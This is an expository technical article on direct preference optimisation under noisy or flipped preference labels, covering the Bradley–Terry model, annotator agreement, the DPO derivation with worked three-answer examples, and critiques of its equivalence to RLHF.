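# Direct preference optimisation with noisy or corrupted preference labels

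## Preference labels and the ways they go wrong

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as better. People write some of these labels and language models write many more, and both sometimes mark the worse answer as better. Standard DPO treats every label as correct. Researchers have proposed many variants that allow for reversed labels, and judging them requires understanding what makes a label wrong and how many wrong labels real datasets contain.

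A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x. This distribution, written π(y|x), is called the model's policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions. Preference training normally starts from a model already trained to imitate good answers through supervised fine-tuning. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

Before DPO, training on preference labels usually took two stages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this procedure to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs. They used the pairs to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number r(x, y), which is higher for answers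 that people tend to prefer. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the policy wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy to produce higher-scoring answers.

A policy can learn to earn high scores with answers that are not in fact good, so the team charged it for moving away from the supervised model. The charge is a KL divergence: the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference policy would rarely give. Leaving aside an optional extra term for ordinary text prediction, reinforcement learning maximises

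average reward − β × (KL divergence of π from π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. DPO aims at the same objective with one loss on the labelled pairs, and needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

In 2026 DPO is still a common stage in training open models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) used it both on a fixed dataset and in an online form, though *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) went straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert regards DPO as a way to get a solid model but not the best one.

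Lambert notes that most DPO data now carries labels from a strong language model. The Apertus developers kept the prompts of an existing dataset, discarded its answers and labels, and relied on judge models for new ones. A reward model scored the answers for *Ministral 3* (2026), which went through online DPO after reinforcement learning. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) used pairs labelled without a judge. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote the answer labelled better, and a model from the same family with 0.6 billion wrote the other. Such a label is wrong whenever the smaller model writes the better answer.

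### Close calls in the Bradley–Terry model

Training a reward model takes an assumption about how labels arise, and DPO makes the same one. Under the Bradley–Terry model every answer has a reward, and the probability that annotators prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability for the choices labellers made.

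At a gap of 1, the better answer loses 27% of its comparisons. Under the model, none of these losses is an error. The training procedure uses the 73 to 27 split to estimate that the gap is 1 and not 5. Changing the labels so that the better answer always won would push the estimated gap towards infinity.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether real choices follow the logistic curve. The team computed the gap between two answers' scores under a reward model and checked how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scoring answer. The results lay very close to the curve for a model trained only on helpfulness data, but a model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. The check reveals little about wrong labels because it compares scores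 with the recorded labels, so a reward model whose scores reflect some random label reversals can also pass.

### Five kinds of error

The simplest departure from Bradley–Terry is a flip at a constant rate. An annotator makes a choice, and with probability ε the dataset shows the opposite, whatever the prompt and the answers. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, define noise this way and call it the standard assumption in the field. Let p be the clean probability that y₁ wins. It wins on record if it won and the label survived, which has probability p(1 − ε), or if it lost and the label flipped, which has probability (1 − p)ε. The observed probability q is the sum:

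q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If each preference label is flipped with constant probability ε = 0.2, an answer that every careful judge would prefer still loses one recorded comparison in five. Under the Bradley–Terry model alone, the losing share approaches zero as the reward gap between the two answers grows, but constant flips keep it from falling below ε.

Liang and colleagues use "clean" in two senses. In one theorem, they treat a clean label as a draw from the Bradley–Terry model, so it sometimes favours the worse answer. In a footnote to the next theorem, they assume that every clean label has a Bradley–Terry probability above one half, so it always favours the better answer. Under the second definition, any label that favours the worse answer counts as noise, even when the two answers are close in quality, so a dataset with no recording errors could have a high noise rate. The formula for q,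 with p given by Bradley–Terry, uses the first definition.

Annotators plainly make mistakes more often on some pairs than on others, so a constant flip rate is a convenient simplification. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the researchers who built its dataset agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same policy, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a model's summary and one written by a person. The Bradley–Terry model explains some of that difference, since hard pairs have small reward gaps. But agreement rose to about 95% when the researchers had discussed the comparisons, which suggests that many of the first verdicts were oversights (or that people who discuss a question tend to converge). If the flip rate varies from pair to pair, the formula for q still holds for each pair separately,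 but no single ε corrects the whole dataset.

Label errors can also depend on features of the answer. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, name length and confident wording as superficial cues that mislead annotators. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but they still often preferred answers with web links that did not work. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports a regression of overall quality scores on ten types of error, in which refusing to answer had the largest weight and factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. Collecting more labels averages out random flips but not these errors, because the new labels share the same bias.

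Labels can also be forced choices between equally good answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) removed the longest texts from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs whose annotators could declare a tie, and found that 26.32% of the remaining annotations were ties. Without that option, annotators have to pick one answer even when they consider the two equal. Strictly, the resulting label cannot be a flip, because if p is one half, the formula gives q = one half for every ε, and neither label is wrong. The choice is random, but training still pushes the model towards preferring the chosen answer. Cho and colleagues therefore treat ties as a separate category from clean and flipped labels.

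In a small test from *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), most of the ordinary disagreement between annotators involved ties. Trained in-house annotators and people hired from the general public judged the same 209 pairs, with "same quality" as a third option. The groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other saw none. Without the third option, some of those pairs would have received contradictory labels.

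Finally, an adversary may choose to flip the labels whose reversal does the most damage, so the overall flip rate is a poor measure of the harm.

### From disagreement to error

Researchers can't measure the flip rate of a real dataset directly, because they would need the clean labels. They measure how often annotators agree instead, but the disagreement rate is not the error rate, and simple arithmetic shows how much the two differ.

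Suppose that every pair has one clearly right answer and that two annotators err independently, each with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is a = (1 − e)² + e². Solving for the smaller root gives e = (1 − √(2a − 1))/2. Agreement of 73% therefore implies that each annotator errs on about 16% of pairs, where the naive reading would have said 27%. Applied to the InstructGPT labellers and to the summarisation data, the formula gives:

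| Who compared answers | Agreement | Implied error rate for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT, labellers who produced training data | 72.6% | 16% |
| InstructGPT, held-out labellers | 77.3% | 13% |
| Summaries, labellers across the training data | 72% | 17% |
| Summaries, researchers on the hardest pairs | 65% | 23% |
| Summaries, researchers on the easiest pairs | 80% | 11% |

(The held-out InstructGPT labellers, oddly, had not taken the screening test that the others had to pass.)

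One rough check is consistent with the assumption that labellers' errors are independent. In the summarisation project, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time on a subset of the data, and the majority of three labellers did so 77% of the time. Given that the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, the arithmetic above predicts about 78% for the majority.

The assumption that every pair has a clear answer is much harder to defend. Suppose no labels are flipped, but the pairs are close enough that each annotator independently picks the better answer with probability p = 0.84. Agreement is again 73%, because the equation is the same with 1 − p in place of e. A 16% flip rate on clear pairs therefore produces the same agreement as no flips on close pairs. Shared biases instead make the estimated flip rate too low, because two annotators who both prefer a longer,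 worse answer agree with each other.

The estimated error rate also depends on how reliable the comparison labels are. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which the team called poor. The crowdworkers erred on about a quarter of the pairs if both groups were equally fallible, or on 37% if the researchers were always right.

Papers on robust training most often quote a preference noise rate of 20% to 40%, a range that Liang and colleagues compiled from earlier studies of human and machine annotators. If that range measures disagreement between two equally reliable annotators on clear pairs, it corresponds to error rates of roughly 11% to 28%. Experiments that flip 40% of labels at random may therefore test conditions much harsher than those in ordinary data. Such experiments may also be gentler in one respect, because random flips do not consistently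 favour one kind of response.

Much disagreement between annotators is not error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations in MultiPref, which has four annotators for each pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. After excluding pairs on which every annotator called a tie or had only a slight preference, they found annotators on opposite sides in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures are high partly because each pair had several annotators. If four annotators each err independently on 12% of clear pairs, they will split on 40% of them.

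Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the split pairs to find the causes. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as the answer's length or complexity, or an ambiguous prompt. Mistakes in the answers, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. When two people want different amounts of detail, neither label is a corrupted version of the other, and a method that "corrects" the minority label replaces one person's preference with another's. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement, so an estimate of disagreement based on it would be too low.

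Individual annotators are not very consistent either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave on similar prompts, and counted a conflict when they differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator had conflicts in more than half of these pairs in the PRISM dataset and in roughly a third in PluriHarms. Some of these differences may be reasonable because the prompts were not identical, but rates this high make it doubtful that every preference pair has a stable, clean label to recover.

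### Labels written by models

*UltraFeedback* (2023) is among the most widely used preference datasets for DPO. It contains scores from GPT-4 alongside written critiques. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the examples by score and found that some answers with the top score of 10 had highly negative critiques. It traced the problem to about 2,000 examples and reported a bug. Some of these labels marked a bad answer as the preferred one, and the errors were neither random nor a matter of taste.

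In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to check the labels in five open DPO datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the model agreed with the label in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, which consists entirely of code, where mistakes are easier to spot. A second reward model gave similar results. As with human annotators, either the label or the reward model may be wrong when they disagree. If both made errors independently and at the same rate, 75% agreement would imply an error rate of about 15% for each.

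Each reward model also scores responses by its own standard. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the dataset's ordering on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a model trained to rate safety agreed on 45.2%, which is worse than chance. An audit of these labels would therefore report about a quarter of them as reversed if it used either general-purpose model, and more than half if it used the safety model.

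## From reward maximisation to a loss on the policy alone

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to skip the second stage of the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For any reward, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has an exact formula. Solving that formula for the reward expresses it in terms of the policy, so the policy can be fitted to the labels directly.

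In a toy example for checking each step, a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy assigns them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and β = 1.

### The best policy for a known reward

Fix one prompt x, and write E_π for an average over the answers that a policy π generates. The objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β E_π[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

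Both averages run over the same answers, so they combine into one. Taking −β outside gives

J(π) = −β E_π[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β].

Because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), everything inside the brackets fits into a single logarithm:

J(π) = −β E_π[log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) )].

This average would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. Its values are positive, but in general they don't sum to 1. Their sum is the partition function,

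Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

and dividing by it produces a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Replacing the denominator with Z(x) π*(y|x) and moving log Z(x) out of the average leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*),

where KL(π ‖ π*), the KL divergence of π from π*, is the only part that depends on π. It is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π* itself, and every other policy falls short of it by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*).

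In the example, Z = 1.359 + 2.217 + 0.2 = 3.776, and the formula gives:

| Answer | π_ref | Reward | π_ref × exp(r) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.360 | −0.329 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.587 | 0.671 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.053 | −1.329 |

The optimal policy achieves β log Z = 1.329. Staying at the reference policy achieves 1.1, which is its average reward with no penalty. Always answering B gets the top reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of log(1/0.3) = 1.204, which leaves 0.796, so it is worse than not training. Answer A loses probability even though its reward is positive, because an answer becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds β log Z, and A's reward of 1 is below 1.329.

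The penalty strength β determines how far π* moves. At β = 0.5 the three probabilities become 0.18, 0.81 and 0.01. At β = 5 they are 0.49, 0.36 and 0.16, so A remains the most likely answer although B has the higher reward.

Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula to earlier work. It had been hard to use because Z is a sum over all possible answers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) allows about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens.

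### Why the partition function cancels

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward of π*, which can be computed from only the probabilities that two language models assign to one answer. The second term is still intractable, but it is the same for every answer to the prompt.

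Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that y₁ beats y₂ depends only on r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Both rewards contain β log Z(x), so it drops out of the difference:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) ).

In the example, the log-ratios in the last column of the table are all 1.329 lower than the rewards, because β log Z = 1.329. This offset cancels when one log-ratio is subtracted from another, so B still leads A by 0.671 + 0.329 = 1, and A still leads C by −0.329 + 1.329 = 1. The optimal policy therefore implies, as the rewards do, that B beats A in 73% of comparisons and beats C in 88%.

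Z cancels only if both answers respond to the same prompt and the label depends on the rewards only through their difference. Z would remain if the label depended on the absolute level of a reward, for instance if annotators rejected any answer below some standard. Z still cancels when a flip rate is applied to the Bradley–Terry probability.

Comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt, so dropping that constant loses no information about preferences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to a reward changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy. Among rewards that differ only in this way, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, so the substitution can still represent any Bradley–Terry preferences. Because the constant can differ between prompts, implicit rewards for answers to different prompts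 are not directly comparable.

### The loss and its gradient

So far π* has been the optimum for a known reward. In practice nobody knows the reward, but there are labels, and the last formula gives the probability of each label in terms of a policy. DPO replaces π* with the policy in training, π, and adjusts it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Write y_w for the answer labelled better and y_l for the other. The margin is the difference between their implicit rewards,

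m = β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)),

and the loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the label's probability:

loss = −log σ(m).

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's output. Computing it takes four numbers per pair, the log-probabilities of both answers under the model being trained and under the frozen one, each summed over the answer's tokens. The model generates no text during training, and the code for the loss in Rafailov and colleagues' appendix is only a few lines long.

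The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). Applying the chain rule to the margin, in which the reference policy is constant, gives the gradient with respect to the model's parameters:

∇loss = −β σ(−m) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

An update moves against the gradient, so it raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l. The factor σ(−m) is the gradient weight. (An appendix to the paper swaps the two answers in this formula, but the main text is correct.) Training starts with π = π_ref, where every margin is 0 and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.95 at a margin of −3. It equals the probability that the current policy assigns to the opposite label, so pairs whose labels are least probable under the current policy have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues report that removing the weight could make the language model degenerate.

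These weights also explain where training settles. Suppose B beats A in a fraction p of their comparisons, and let m be the margin of B over A. Labels for B push the margin up with strength p σ(−m), and labels for A push it down with strength (1 − p) σ(m). The net upward push is p − σ(m), which is zero when σ(m) = p. In the example, p = 0.731, so the margin settles at 1, the true reward gap. As in reward-model training, only the comparisons that B lost stop the margin from growing.

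Rafailov and colleagues tested how well the DPO loss optimises the original objective in a setting where they could measure the true reward. GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Across 22 training runs, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO received the classifier's scores directly. Since both methods have the same objective, PPO must have failed to reach the optimum. DPO did well even though the labels didn't follow the Bradley–Terry model assumed in its derivation, because the answer with the higher score always won.

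With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's did so 57% of the time. These experiments used models of at most 6 billion parameters.

### What each step assumes

The derivation relies on the Bradley–Terry model to turn labels into reward differences. If real preferences have another structure, DPO still fits a reward, but that reward may not match anyone's preferences. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two-thirds of comparisons, and the dataset contains the three pairs equally often. The best-fitting rewards are then all equal, and DPO leaves the policy at the reference. An RLHF reward model would fit the same equal rewards. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that, when annotators have different preferences, DPO produces the same policy as RLHF run on the fitted reward with the same β, because DPO's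 loss is the reward-fitting loss written in terms of the policy. Labels that violate Bradley–Terry, including reversed ones, therefore distort the results of both methods.

The reference policy must also give every answer a positive probability. Otherwise the log-ratio is undefined, and no reward can give a missing answer positive probability under π*. Language models normally satisfy this in theory because their output layer gives every token some probability, but that probability may be minute. At β = 0.1, an answer that the reference policy gives 10^20 times less often than another needs a reward 4.6 higher to be equally likely under π*.

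Coverage also matters for learning from a limited number of labels. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) studied log-linear policies, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of fixed features. Training only the last layer of a language model gives such a policy. With n clean labels and d parameters, the error in the learned parameters shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). Turning this into a guarantee about reward also requires the reference policy's answers to cover the feature space well. A related problem is that public preference datasets often contain answers from some other model. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference policy on the answers labelled better, to bring it closer to the data.

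The loss constrains only answers that appear in comparisons. If the dataset compares A with B but never includes C, DPO fixes the ratio π(B)/π(A) at 1.63 but does not constrain the probability of C. A policy that answers C 90% of the time, A 3.8% and B 6.2% has exactly the same loss as π*, but its penalised objective is about −1.0, compared with the optimum of 1.33. Adding comparisons of B with C would determine all three probabilities. A and C need not be compared directly, because reward differences add up along a chain of comparisons.

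Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, state the requirement as the condition that the comparisons for each prompt form a connected graph. They expect datasets with reasonable coverage to satisfy it. But a typical dataset has one pair per prompt, which is trivially connected and leaves out almost every possible answer. How training affects the remaining answers depends on how the network generalises from other prompts. A reward model has the same gap in its data, since the labels don't determine its score for C. RLHF has one advantage here, because the policy generates its own answers during reinforcement learning. A drift towards C would therefore immediately incur a KL penalty, whereas DPO would never sample C.

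The remaining assumptions are that some setting of the network's parameters produces π* and that training finds it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) points out that Rafailov and colleagues treat policies and rewards as tables with a free entry for each prompt-answer pair. The equivalence of DPO and RLHF at their optima is straightforward for such tables, and for any classes of policies and rewards that contain the true optimum. A real network has far fewer parameters than such a table would have entries.

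### When the policy cannot reach the optimum

The most substantial criticism of the equivalence starts from this last point. A 2024 workshop paper, *Unavoidable Learning Constraints Alter the Foundations of Direct Preference Optimization*, argued that DPO's central substitution no longer holds once training is constrained. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) developed the argument in full in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*. Their constraints include limited network capacity, early stopping, weight decay and machine precision. Training for a single pass through the data, for example, restricts the policy to what a limited number of updates can reach.

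Their proof takes β = 1 and two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy. In this case the RLHF loss reduces to KL(π ‖ π*), as in the derivation above, and the DPO loss reduces to KL(π* ‖ π). Both are zero at π = π*, so minimising either loss gives π* if the policy can reach it. If constraints keep the policy from reaching π*, the two losses penalise its errors differently. KL(π ‖ π*) is large when the policy often gives answers that are rare under π*, whereas KL(π* ‖ π) is large when the policy rarely gives answers that are common under π*.

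Hu and colleagues confirmed the difference in a simulation with three answers, where they added the same weight-decay penalty to both losses. The two learned policies were almost identical without the penalty and grew considerably further apart as it increased.

The example shows how much can go wrong even with clean labels. Suppose the network cannot distinguish B from C, so that training always changes their probabilities by the same factor and keeps them in the ratio 3 to 2. Their average reward is then 1.2, slightly more than A's, and maximising the penalised objective raises their joint probability from 0.50 to 0.55. DPO's result depends on which pairs the dataset contains:

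| Training | Joint probability of B and C | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (reference policy) | 0.50 | 1.100 |
| Reinforcement learning with the true rewards | 0.55 | 1.110 |
| DPO, pairs as frequent as the reference policy would produce them | 0.546 | 1.109 |
| DPO, A meets C three times as often as it meets B | 0.38 | 1.077 |

In the last row, A wins most of its comparisons because it is mostly compared with the worst answer. The network can fit this only by lowering B and C together, and the policy ends up with less reward than it had before training. *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk on this kind of failure, adds that training can also reverse the policy's initial order of preference. It also says that there is in general no way to predict whether a given dataset will lead to a good outcome.

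DPO can be partly defended against this criticism. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) proves that standard DPO has the same optimal solutions as fitting a reward model and then maximising its reward with a KL penalty, even when the class of policies is restricted. This holds only if the reward model has a matching restriction, which in the example means giving B and C equal scores. The reward model would then fit the same misleading gap to the lopsided dataset, and reinforcement learning would also lower the joint probability of B and C to 0.38. The damage therefore comes from the restriction and the choice of pairs, and leaving out the reward model does not add to it.

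The answer is only partial because a separate reward model need not have the policy's limitations. Developers can make it larger or train it on more data. But they often initialise it from the same supervised model as the policy, in which case the two may well share limitations.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* gives error bounds that show how the trade-off between RLHF and DPO depends on sample size. With n labels, exact optimisation and a reward that the model class can represent, the statistical part of the error is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the dimensions of the reward model and the policy. DPO's term falls faster as n grows, but it grows as β shrinks or d_P increases. If the reward lies outside the model class, each bound gains a term that does not shrink with more labels. RLHF's extra term accounts for the reward model's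 approximation error, and DPO's is β times a KL divergence between the learnable policy and the optimal one.

Full optimisation can also be undesirable. When a dataset has one label for each pair, every recorded preference looks certain. Hu and colleagues note that the unconstrained minimiser of the DPO loss then ignores the reference policy for every value of β, so developers depend on early stopping and similar constraints to keep the policy near its starting point. But these constraints break the link with RLHF. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that DPO has practical value, but conclude that its derivation from reward maximisation is not enough to explain that value.

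### When the reference policy prefers the worse answer

Yang and colleagues, in their ICML 2026 paper, make a stronger claim. They argue that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective if and only if π* gives the better answer in every pair the higher probability. The formula for π* does not guarantee this:

log(π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x)) = log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β.

If the reference policy favours the worse answer strongly enough, the right-hand side is negative. For B and A in the example it equals −0.51 + 1/β, which is negative whenever β exceeds 1.96, so A was still ahead of B at β = 5. According to Yang and colleagues, this ordering is the best compromise between reward and penalty under RLHF, while DPO keeps pushing B upwards and so has a different optimum.

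This is mistaken when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. B beats A in 73% of comparisons whatever the value of β, so DPO's margin settles at 1. At β = 5, that margin gives exactly the optimal probabilities, 0.49 for A and 0.36 for B, so A remains the more likely response. Raising the margin to 2 would lower the loss on the comparisons that B won but increase it on those that A won, and the average loss for the pair would rise from 0.58 to 0.66.

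Yang and colleagues reach the opposite result because they count each pair in only one direction in the relevant part of their proof. They shift π* slightly towards the better answer and note that the loss decreases for comparisons that answer won, but they leave out the comparisons it lost. This step doesn't use the assumption that π* orders the pair wrongly, so if it were valid, it would also show that π* fails to minimise the DPO loss for correctly ordered pairs, which contradicts the other half of their theorem. They acknowledge in their appendix that the algebraic substitution holds whichever answer π* prefers.

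The one-directional calculation does describe datasets with a single label per pair, where nothing limits the growth of the margin. But nothing limits it on any pair in such a dataset, whichever response the reference policy gives higher probability, and a reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem.

Yang and colleagues are right that a poor reference policy can leave better answers less likely than worse ones after training. They report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, but this figure is less alarming than it looks. The reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the reward term averaged only 0.20, so the violation rate is little more than the share of pairs in which the reference policy gives the better answer the lower total probability. Because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, long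 answers tend to have far lower probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality.

The reward term is also suspiciously small. At β = 0.1, its average of 0.20 corresponds to an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better answer wins only 50.5% of the time at that gap. Either the labels were almost random or, more likely, the reward scores were not on the Bradley–Terry scale. Larger gaps would give a lower violation rate.

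Their account of the gradient is more useful. Suppose the reference log-ratio for a pair is −46.7, one standard deviation below zero. By the time training has made the two answers equally likely, the margin is 4.67 and the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.009, so DPO's updates on this pair become very small before the better answer becomes more likely than the other. This is what the penalised objective requires, since a margin of 4.67 already corresponds to 99% confidence in the label, but it may disappoint a developer who wants the better answer to become the more likely one.

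To test this effect, Yang and colleagues spoiled the reference policy by training it on the answers labelled worse in 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset. They then ran DPO on the rest and compared it with their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which subtracts an amount from the margin inside the loss so that the weight stays high for longer. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to everyday requests, DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. With the ordinary reference policy and an older judge model, the gap was much smaller, at 25.1% for DPO and 26.6% for CPO. The spoiled-reference test is evidence that DPO depends on a good reference policy, but it provides little evidence about whether RLHF would have done better, because it did not include reinforcement learning from the same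 starting points.

CPO trains the policy to prefer the answer labelled better in every pair, which is desirable only if the labels are right. If a label is reversed, training pushes the policy to prefer the worse answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that stricter adherence to the data may amplify its biases, and suggest a smaller extra margin when developers are less confident in their labels.

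## What plain DPO learns from flipped labels

Flipping labels at a constant rate makes DPO less confident in every preference, provided it has enough labels to average over. When each pair has only one label, a flexible model can fit the flipped labels instead. Real training falls between these two cases.

### Unlimited labels: smaller margins

DPO's margin for a pair settles where σ(m) equals the share of recorded comparisons that the answer wins. When labels flip at a constant rate ε, that share is q, so

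m = logit(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), where q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

An answer with clean probability 0.9 should have a margin of 2.20. At ε = 0.2 it wins only 74% of its recorded comparisons, and its margin settles at 1.05. The same calculation for other reward gaps gives:

| True reward gap | Margin at ε = 0.1 | Margin at ε = 0.2 | Margin at ε = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
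| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

For small gaps, flips multiply the margin by about 1 − 2ε. Large gaps shrink by more, because no margin can exceed log((1 − ε)/ε). Liang and colleagues prove the same result in terms of probabilities, showing that the preference probability DPO learns is off by 2ε|p − ½|. This error is zero for ties and largest for the clearest preferences.

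Training moves the log-ratio between two answers' probabilities by m/β, so halving every margin has the same effect on the policy as doubling β. A developer who knew ε could undo the shrinkage on close pairs by lowering β to (1 − 2ε)β, but the margins on clear pairs would still be too small.

As long as ε is below one half, q is above one half exactly when p is, so flips at a constant rate never reverse the preference in a pair that the dataset compares directly. Flips can reverse it if their rate depends on the pair. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lets the flip probability η vary with the prompt and the two answers. If annotators get a pair wrong 60% of the time, an answer with p = 0.9 wins 42% of its recorded comparisons, and its margin is −0.32.

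Much lower flip rates can reverse the ranking of two answers that were never compared with each other. Suppose B's true reward is 2 higher than C's and A's is 1 higher than C's, and the dataset compares A and B only with C. If annotators flip 30% of the labels on B against C, perhaps because B is short, and none on A against C, B's learned margin over C drops to 0.63 while A's stays at 1. DPO therefore ranks A above B.

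Liang and colleagues argue that one-sided flips are equivalent to symmetric ones, since swapping the positions of the two answers also swaps the label. This argument covers a bias towards whichever answer comes first, provided the order is random, but not a bias towards longer answers. If annotators reverse half of the shorter answer's wins and none of the longer answer's, a short answer that would win 90% of the time with correct labels is recorded as winning only 45% of the time.

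### No reward function fits the flipped data

In the example with three answers, the true margins add up: B leads A by 1, A leads C by 1, and B leads C by 2. At ε = 0.2, the recorded comparisons of B with A and of A with C each give a margin of 0.569, which would put B ahead of C by 1.139. But the recorded comparisons of B with C give 0.987, because flips shrink large margins more than small ones. No reward function produces all three margins, so the flipped labels no longer follow the Bradley–Terry model, even though the clean ones did.

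When no available reward fits the observed preferences, DPO with unlimited data chooses the reward whose preference probabilities are closest to the observed ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*). The paper assumes clean labels, and the misfit it analyses arises because the policy has too few parameters to express the true reward. Flipped labels cause a misfit even when the policy can express any reward, and DPO then weights the pairs in the same way.

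The outcome therefore depends on which pairs were compared. With β = 1, ε = 0.2 and the reference policy from the earlier example, which earns an average reward of 1.1, DPO gives:

| Labels and pairs compared | B's lead over A | A's lead over C | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean labels, any of the sets below | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 1.53 |
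| Flipped, B–A and A–C | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| Flipped, B–A and B–C | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 1.34 |
| Flipped, A–C and B–C | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 1.32 |
| Flipped, all three equally often | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 1.34 |

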